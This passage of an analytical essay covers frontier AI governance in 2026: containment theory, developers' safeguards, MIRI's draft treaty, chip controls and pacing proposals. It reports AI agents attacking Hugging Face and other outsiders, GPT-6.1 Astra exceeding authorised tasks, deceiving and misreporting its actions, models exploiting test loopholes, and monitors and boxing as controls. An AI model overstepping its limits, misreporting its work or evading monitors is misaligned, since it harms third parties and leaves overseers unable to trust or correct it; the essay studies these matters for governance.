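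Leicht and Phillips-Robins are more positive about the delay. They write that "a few weeks' lead time might have been all that defenders needed", and give Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks as examples. Their claim seems right for companies with large security teams that can send updates directly to their users. It is too optimistic about volunteer projects, where most reported vulnerabilities were still unfixed after five months.

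Anthropic's decision therefore came about nine weeks before the public could use a comparable Anthropic model with safeguards, and roughly four months before an open-weight model came close on one demanding test. The decision did not cause all of that delay, since open models would have lagged behind a public Mythos too. Withholding the model gave defenders a period of access while most attackers had none, although GPT-5.5 reduced that advantage almost at once. Even so, the repairs to browsers, operating systems and security products protect a very large number of people, and the public waited only a short time for a comparable model.

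The government's restrictions in June achieved much less. They kept Fable off the market for less than three weeks, because of a technique that, by Anthropic's account, exposed nothing unusual. They did not apply to freely available models. They also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant to help, though the order did not cover the older Mythos Preview. The main lasting results were a somewhat stricter classifier and closer cooperation between Anthropic and government testers.

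A similar delay might give less protection against other dangers. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider Mythos an easy case in some ways, because a company can repair its code in days and send the fix over the internet. If the next withheld model could help someone make a biological weapon, defenders would need vaccines, monitoring for new diseases and stocks of protective equipment. A few months would be too short to build these from nothing.

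## Keeping a running AI system within set limits

Even a developer that shares its model with nobody has to run it, if only to test it, and keep it within limits. For most software, this is ordinary security work. Some computer scientists argue that nobody could ever be certain of keeping a sufficiently capable AI within limits.

### A proof that no general safety check exists

The best-known version of this argument appears in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). It builds on a result Alan Turing published in the 1930s about the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program will finish or run forever. Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every possible program and input.

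If such a procedure existed, a programmer could use it to write a program, C, that reads the text of any program and finds out whether that program would finish when given its own text. C then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "finishes" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". When C is given its own text, either answer about C is wrong, so the procedure cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm:

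1. Suppose a procedure called Harm could take any program and input and always correctly answer whether running them would hurt people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm. It runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something that certainly hurts people.
3. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful step. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T finishes.
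4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether T finishes. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Nobody has to run HaltHarm for the proof to work. The contradiction comes from assuming that a procedure could always judge it correctly.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the proof to AI by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Guaranteeing its safety would then mean judging every possible program. They add that people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived, because a related theorem from 1953 also rules out a general test for superintelligence.

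In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca said that AI that matched people's general abilities might be a century or more away, and that if it never arrived, the theorem would be "just a theoretical exercise" (Yuan, 2021).

### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out any single procedure that works for all programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies extreme risks, points out that it may still be possible to check a particular program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have even proved that an operating system does what its designers specified.

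Particular programs can still be extremely hard to check. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When they wrote, mathematicians had identified the record holders only for machines with up to four internal states. The best known five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and no one had proved whether about 40 others would ever stop. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024. A frontier model is far more complicated than any of these machines.

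An operator can also refuse to run any program that nobody can check. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Their proof depends on the second condition, since anyone can prevent harm by blocking everything. A cautious checker could label each program "safe" or "unknown", and the operator could run only the safe ones, though some harmless programs would then never run.

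Suppose an operator sets a time limit of one hour for every program. The operator can then find out whether HaltHarm would reach its harmful step within the limit by running T by itself for an hour. However, the limit also blocks useful programs that need longer.

CSER suggests that designers could avoid the problem by building AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Companies have mostly done the reverse. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes current systems that browse the internet, write code and run it, so products already on sale come close to running arbitrary programs.

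In practice, though, other obstacles probably matter more than the halting problem. The proof assumes the checker has a perfect definition of harm, which no real operator has. An operator would also need to predict how people and other computers will respond to what the system does. And engineers did not write a model's weights line by line, so the methods that work for an operating system are hard to apply to a model.

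Developers therefore rely on samples of behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company cannot put a model in every situation it might meet, so it has to draw conclusions from more limited tests. These can make a model look better or worse behaved than it is. In one study, models that often tried to work out what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The results were still informative, because models that scored better in the tests tended to behave better outside them.

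The theorem from Alfonseca and colleagues is sound but supports less than their paper's title suggests. They accept that an approximate check might have a very small error rate, though never zero, and note that people use smartphones every day without any formal guarantee of safety. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* draws on several fields to argue that nobody can fully control advanced AI, which also leaves room for partial control.

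Whether a small error rate is acceptable depends on how many actions the system takes and how much harm one mistake could do. If a check fails once in a million actions and a company's agents take ten million actions a day, the check fails about ten times a day. That may be tolerable for agents that sort email, but not for a system that could cause a catastrophe with a single action.

### Why a sealed system is of little use

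The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed four ways of limiting what a powerful AI can do, as opposed to shaping its aims, which is the task of alignment. Alfonseca and colleagues summarise them:

- Boxing: isolating the system physically, or restricting what information goes in and out.
- Stunting: running it on weaker hardware or training it on poorer data. Moonshot's removal of hacking material from its training data is a mild example.
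- Tripwires: shutting it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous.
- Incentives: making it depend on rewards that people control.

Boxing, which means isolating an AI from the outside world, seems the most secure method, but it also shows the conflict between safety and usefulness most clearly. A computer in a sealed metal room with no outside connection could hardly hurt anyone, but its owners would get nothing from it. Once they read its answers, those answers can affect the world by misleading or persuading them.

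One proposal is to let the system answer only yes or no. Twenty answers can single out one of about a million possibilities (2²⁰), which might be enough to choose a promising drug from a chemical library. But writing a 10,000-character program would take tens of thousands of answers, so the restriction rules out much of what customers want. It also does not remove the danger. If chemists make the chosen drug but cannot judge the choice themselves, the system has still affected the world.

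The dilemma is mildest where people can check an answer without trusting its source. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. A system with no internet access could in principle produce proofs.

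Most commercial work requires giving an AI agent access that it could misuse. An agent that repairs a company's software has to be able to change it, and the same permission would let it do damage. According to AISI's primer, potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task. Operators usually compromise by granting some access and monitoring what the agent does with it. The monitor is often another AI model, which can block an action or call in a person.

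### How well the limits held in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) quotes analysts who partly blamed OpenAI for not fully isolating its test environment. Systems from other companies also attacked outsiders during the year. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei came close to admitting that the summer's incidents were avoidable errors. Amodei compared the task ahead to commercial aviation, where competing companies developed a strong safety culture.

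If Amodei is right, better engineering would have prevented these particular failures. That is encouraging for present systems, but the same precautions may not be enough for a more capable model. In December AISI reported that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

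OpenAI responded to the July attack by slowing down. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

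On 18 November OpenAI published new safeguards, summarised in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Bostrom calls such measures boxing and tripwires. The automatic stop probably matters more than the manual one, because a program can send a great many requests in 35 seconds.

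### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Limits on a running system are easier to maintain if the system tends to respect them. On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not respect limits well enough. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions. A user who relies on an inaccurate account may not find out that the model has overstepped.

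Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that Astra had also improved by becoming less inclined to give up on hard tasks. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it may also be connected to the safety concerns, because some of the obstacles an agent meets are limits set by its operators.

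The case is evidence that testing can work. OpenAI found the faults before release and accepted a commercial cost, which Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes as rare for a major developer. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports independent tests of how often models exploit loopholes instead of doing the task properly. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate of any model, 0.8 per cent, against 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test covered only 25 scenarios, and exploiting loopholes is not quite the fault that stopped GPT-6.1, but the result suggests that a new model need not be harder to keep within limits than the last.

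### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A developer can keep using a model it has shelved. By November, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether this should become normal for frontier models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

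Keeping a model for internal use has advantages. Criminals cannot buy access, rivals cannot train their own models on its answers, and the developer can in principle watch everything the model does. But internal use does little to limit the running system, and the July attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI used only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

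Internal use may even give a model access to the code and safeguards of its successors, because AI companies use their systems to speed up AI research. Outsiders would also find it hard to judge the danger because, as Inc. Russia points out, nobody can independently assess the employees' warnings while the models' characteristics remain secret. Some employees fear that executives will put profit before safety, and a policy of internal use would leave those executives in charge of the most powerful systems.

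As a compromise, developers could let outsiders use the strongest models only through products for particular fields, such as science, mathematics or business. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports this idea and researchers' warnings that internal testing and use are risky too. Such products could reduce misuse by customers, but the full model would still run behind them.

### Building narrower systems, or waiting

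A more thorough approach is to build systems with fewer abilities. A program that only reads X-rays doesn't need internet access or the ability to run new code, so its operators can restrict it severely without losing anything. CSER argues that designers can also make programs more transparent and easier to verify. For some narrow tasks, such as scheduling trains, engineers already use formal proofs of safety.

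Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that narrow systems would satisfy people who want AI to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, problems that require broad knowledge of the world. Useful and dangerous abilities can also be hard to separate, as with programming and hacking in Mythos Preview, so a model narrow enough to be harmless may also be a worse programmer. Narrow systems are therefore a good substitute for frontier AI in some uses, but not for the general-purpose agents that companies are competing to build.

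The other response is not to build the most capable systems yet. This extends the cautious operator's rule to training, so that developers should not train a system that nobody can check well enough to run. Supporters disagree about how long to wait. Amodei wants a slower pace so that developers make fewer mistakes and have more time for safety research, including research on how models work internally. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a book that superintelligence would inevitably lead to disaster, would not be satisfied with a short delay.

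Companies have begun to pause on their own, at least briefly. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, says that Anthropic delayed pre-training new frontier models by six weeks and described the decision as unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A company that pauses alone cannot stop a less careful rival from building the same system, so OpenAI's leaders now want common industry-wide standards.

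## Stopping or slowing development by agreement

If one country stops development alone, developers elsewhere can catch up, just as competitors can when one company pauses alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a Chinese developer would catch up about six months after the United States stopped. If China also stopped but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. An agreement to prevent development for longer than that would have to cover nearly every country.

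### Why governments might be able to enforce a halt

Frontier training takes few people and a lot of conspicuous equipment. Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, based on the contributors named for six major models and an allowance for companies that publish no such lists. Probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. In 2025 the head of one of Amazon's AI laboratories said he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous computing budget.

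Large AI data centres are hard to hide. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, points out in Persuasion that they use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. AI chips come from the few factories and toolmakers that export controls already target.

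Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, argues that training powerful general AI is so difficult and expensive that not doing it is, in a sense, easy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across intellectual work.) Nobody starts a frontier training run by accident, and a government that wants to stop one has only a few companies to deal with.

This case is convincing for very large training runs that use today's methods, but it would weaken if the methods became cheap. Miotti warns that within a few years, building superintelligence might take so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible.

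### MIRI's draft treaty

Campaigners have been drafting treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues' far more detailed draft of November 2025 would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence until people know how to do so safely.

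The United States and China would lead as the only initial members of an executive council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would run inspections and could change the limits immediately in an emergency, though only for thirty days without the council's approval.

The main limits concern the total number of calculations in a training run, which specialists count in floating-point operations, or FLOP:

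| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Training above 10²² operations but within those limits | Allowed with approval, using listed methods, under inspection |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Unrestricted |
| Linking chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

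The treaty's limit for training a model is 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek used about three times that amount to train its V3 model in 2024. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. That figure is a hundred times the treaty's limit. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train comparable new ones.

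Member states would have 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit and move it into a declared facility. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy new chips, which would give them a reason to join.

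The draft also bans some research, including research on much more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, training across hidden sites, and better AI chips. It allows research on particular uses such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think it unavoidable, because better methods would let developers reach forbidden abilities without exceeding the limit on computing.

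States would punish their own researchers for breaking the rules, perhaps severely. Penalties for states would rise in stages. The council could demand closer monitoring, require a state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its equipment. They would have to publish their reasons and the conditions under which they would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

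Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think the risk of such abuse is worse in the current race, because it could leave ten or fewer people in control of a superintelligence.

### Aguirre's plan to build limits into the chips

Aguirre, a physicist, argues for an international agreement to prohibit a runaway advance to superintelligence, because a developer could escape a national ban by moving abroad. Powerful general AI that already exists would instead need licensing and oversight, which individual countries could largely provide.

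Much of the enforcement would happen inside the hardware. Modern phones already refuse unapproved operating systems and become useless to a thief, and Aguirre wants similar features in AI chips:

- A chip could shut down in a forbidden place, as Hendrycks and colleagues also propose.
- It could connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster.
- It could perform a licensed amount of training or other work and then need new permission.
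- It could run a model no faster than a set speed.

The penalty would be almost automatic, because a regulator could turn a model off by withholding the next permission. This would be quicker than sanctions and much less dangerous than an air strike. Whoever issues the permissions would also have great power over everyone who depends on AI, so countries would have to agree on who that should be.

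Scher and colleagues rely on human inspectors because current chips lack secure features of this kind. They cite an estimate that features able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Existing chips would then need replacing or modifying.

### How inspectors would check, and what they could miss

At a declared data centre, inspectors would first count the chips and compare them with the register. They would then determine whether the chips were running an existing model, which the treaty allows, or training a new one. With the methods of 2025, training moves far more data between chips than running a model does, so slow cables between chips would prevent training but still allow existing models to run. Cameras and readings of power use and heat would provide further evidence. The operator would also declare each job, and inspectors could rerun some to check whether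 the results matched. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Undeclared sites are a harder problem. To find them, the draft by Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers, and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum with their families. Members could also request a "challenge inspection", and the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the whole council would have to consent, so the United States and China could each block inspections of its own sites. The draft therefore gives inspectors the least power over the two states that matter most, although a refusal would look suspicious and each country would still have its own spies.

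Chips that have already disappeared from the records are another weakness. Epoch AI thinks smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China. If 1 per cent of these, or 6,600 H100-equivalents, worked together at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, they could pass the treaty's limit in less than two days and reach 10²⁶ operations in about six months. Intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000. A site with 6,600 falls between the two.

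Better training methods would weaken even a perfect chip register. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could link without monitoring, would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which the treaty treats as impractically slow. If better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the same chips could reach the same ability in 81 days after two years of progress and in nine days after four. At the tenfold rate that Ho of Epoch AI considers most likely, they would need about a week after two years.

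The technical body could respond by lowering its limits, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The research ban is meant to prevent this, but it is also the hardest part to verify, because a few people with ordinary equipment could work on a new approach that needs little computing power.

An agreement would also be harder to enforce now than when MIRI wrote the draft. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously able to speed up progress towards superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By autumn 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*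 reports that METR attributed much of this speedup to help from AI. Inspectors would therefore need to know what permitted models were being used for, as well as whether their owners were training new ones. That could mean examining the private work of companies and individuals.

### When cheating would pay

No inspection system catches everything, so the question is how much it needs to catch. Suppose a state gains G if it secretly builds a forbidden system and loses L if others catch it in time to stop it. With a chance of detection p, cheating does not pay when the expected loss exceeds the expected gain:

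pL > (1 − p)G, or p > G/(G + L)

If a state would gain 10 by breaking the agreement undetected and lose 40 if caught, it is deterred once the chance of detection exceeds 20 per cent. If the system would bring military dominance and the gain is 160, with the same loss, the chance has to exceed 80 per cent.

Inspectors can combine several methods. If three independent methods each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³). This is more than enough when G is 10 but too little when G is 160. Five such methods would give 83 per cent, which is just enough when G is 160. Real methods are not fully independent, however, because a government that hides a data centre from satellites will probably disguise its electricity use too.

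The calculation changes if the state might lose control of what it builds. Suppose the system is worth 160 to a builder that controls it and costs the builder 200 if it escapes control. G is then the average of the two, weighted by their chances, while L is still 40:

| Chance of losing control | Average gain (G) | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 160 | 80% |
| 10% | 124 | 76% |
| 30% | 52 | 57% |
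| 40% | 16 | 29% |
| 50% | −20 | None: cheating is pointless |

Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of losing control reaches about 44 per cent. If the harm from losing control were set at 2,000 instead of 200, which is still modest for a disaster that might kill everyone, a chance of about 7 per cent would be enough.

This explains much of the disagreement about whether a treaty could work. Two people could agree on how many secret projects inspectors would catch and still disagree about the treaty because they disagree about G. MIRI's researchers and Miotti think that nobody could control a superintelligence built with present methods. For a government that shares this view, G is negative, and inspections mainly reassure it that others understand the danger too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever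 wins AI wins". For a government that takes this view, G is enormous, and only near-perfect inspections would be good enough.

A potential cheat acts on its own estimate of G, which may be wrong. Convincing evidence that developers cannot control such systems might therefore deter more cheating than extra inspectors would. The formula also leaves out fear of the other side, which in Grace's game can lead both players to build.

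### The turn to pacing

In September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies began calling for measures milder than a halt. On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He was concerned that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that more capable AI could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

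Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models do show how AI can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon did the same. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

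The second step may run into competition law, which could treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as collusion. Amodei wants the government to grant an exemption. Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, sees such requests as attempts to protect the leading companies from competition, and says that companies wanting to slow down can simply do so. Aiden Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asks why a few dominant companies should set the rules for everyone. The suspicion is reasonable, since an agreed slowdown could preserve the leaders' position. But Sacks does not address the problem that a company slowing down alone falls behind the others.

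On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published further proposals within hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for legislation instead. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes two measures that would directly slow development. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models that passed certain ability levels without matching improvements in safety. Amodei does not say what those levels should be.

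Altman and Brockman propose a limit on AI that would rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. They argue that even a system with good aims could escape human control if it went too far beyond human understanding. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman said society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

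The two plans differ most over who decides. Amodei would have limits set by law, while OpenAI proposes an agreement among companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's proposal is much less developed on these points than MIRI's treaty.

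Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Amodei from the opposite direction to Sacks. He argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices also draws them into racing towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate. METR's findings lend this criticism some support, because the acceleration it measured continued while Amodei was calling for a slowdown. However, its data ended in late October, before Anthropic postponed its next round of pre-training.

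### What a speed limit would measure

An agreed limit on AI development needs a unit of measurement, and on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A lower value of either means better prediction.

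The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's models gained abilities as this figure fell. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at about 0.99, and GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step at about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw dramatic advances in hacking and mathematics. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

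MIRI's limit on operations becomes looser each year, because as methods improve, the same number of operations produces a better model. A limit on perplexity avoids this problem because it applies to the model's performance. Its disadvantage is that inspectors can measure perplexity only once the model has begun to learn, whereas they can calculate the number of operations before a training run begins.

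Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He argued that perplexity reflects only pre-training, while much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for completing tasks. He compared OpenAI's published losses with a general index of ability, on which a higher score is better:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
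| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against scoring below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz similarly notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved a great deal. He adds that scores depend on the test data and on how a model divides up text, which makes them hard to compare across companies.

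Kaplan added that developers could manipulate the measure, and that limiting pre-training alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards at that stage can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. He prefers to combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors, and a delay before companies use a new model to build the next.

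His objections are strong reasons not to use perplexity alone, but OpenAI had proposed using it alongside other evaluations. The more serious problem is that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its own internal code. Embedded evaluators could help, and a limit that was also meant to apply to China would need inspectors whom both governments trusted.

### Washington and Beijing

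Neither government has agreed to slow down. Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and said only China would gain from a slower pace.

The two governments have nevertheless started to cooperate in a small way. During a Chinese state visit to Washington in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already made a narrow agreement in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. It would not limit AI training, but Scher and colleagues suggest starting with such confidence-building measures and working up to a full treaty.

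China says it wants international rules for AI, and in July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But it objects to rules that it thinks would keep it behind. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

Amodei's conditions help explain this reaction. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies, with continued limits on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger action against distillation. China would be agreeing to slow down while the United States kept its lead and the means to extend it. MIRI's draft offers China much more, including an equal veto and access to monitored chips, but it asks the United States to give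 up its advantage.

China's draft export controls on AI hacking tools, published in October, suggest that the Chinese government, like the American one, considers some AI abilities too dangerous to spread freely. The two governments might therefore be able to agree on keeping such tools from criminals. The draft controls are not evidence that China would limit its own development, because a government can restrict what its companies sell abroad and still want the most powerful tools for itself.

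Many observers are pessimistic for these reasons. Martin Wolf, chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, favours seeking an agreement but expects the attempt to fail. Hindustan Times warns that training limits may be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear stockpiles, and that attaching monitoring devices to AI chips would give owners a reason to hide the chips. MIRI's researchers also accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They are betting that it will appear once leaders understand the danger, and want a text ready by then.

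Wolf's position is consistent, because an attempt can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. Talks that produce only a hotline and a shared way of counting chips would still make a later agreement easier. The attempt would do harm if a government slowed its companies because of promises it could not check, so registers and inspections need to be working before either side depends on them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

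Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on a threat of sabotage to restrain superpowers, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state seemed close to an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin by spying and corrupting the training run, then launch cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centre. Each state would know that its rivals could stop it from finishing, so none would have much reason to try.

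Sabotage makes G in the formula harder to obtain, and it requires no agreement. Frontier data centres are vulnerable to it because they are large, fragile and visible. Much of the capability already exists. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges in about 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

Sabotage is a less reliable deterrent than nuclear retaliation. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state relying on sabotage has to strike first, while its rival is still training a model. The evidence will be ambiguous, because a dangerous training run may look much like a commercial one. If the state acts too early, it attacks a business, but if it waits too long, the rival may have finished the model and copied it to other sites.

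The threat of sabotage could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. A government that fears sabotage may hurry to finish before anyone strikes. It also has reason to hide its data centres, bury them or spread them out, which makes its intentions harder to judge. The United States and China, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack, and either might treat the bombing of a major data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states reduce the danger by agreeing in advance on how responses would escalate, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection.

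With those additions, their plan begins to resemble MIRI's, which also keeps force as a last resort. Unlike their plan, MIRI's treaty would set public limits, so a state would know beforehand what might provoke an attack. Members would promise not to retaliate, but those promises would not bind a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, and a member under attack might break them. Strikes can also disrupt inspections, as they did in Iran.

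### How much time negotiators have

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters who contributed now think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

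These forecasts are the judgements of a small group, and they depend heavily on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. Such a large change in one update suggests that the next could also be large, in either direction. But Pachocki also expects rapid change, and thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training could begin as soon as 2027.

If the AI Futures Project is right, negotiators who start now may have about a year before AI can do the research that MIRI's treaty is meant to prohibit. Arms control usually takes much longer. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons in 1991. Secure monitoring features for chips could also take two to five years to develop.

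Some measures could be completed within a year. MIRI's timetable allows 120 days for registering and consolidating chips, and the largest data centres could be located within weeks. Companies can admit evaluators without waiting for a treaty, as Anthropic has done. A ban on research and a worldwide inspection service would probably take longer, unless an accident or a frightening test result changed the minds of both governments at once.

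## Testing models and regulating the companies that build them

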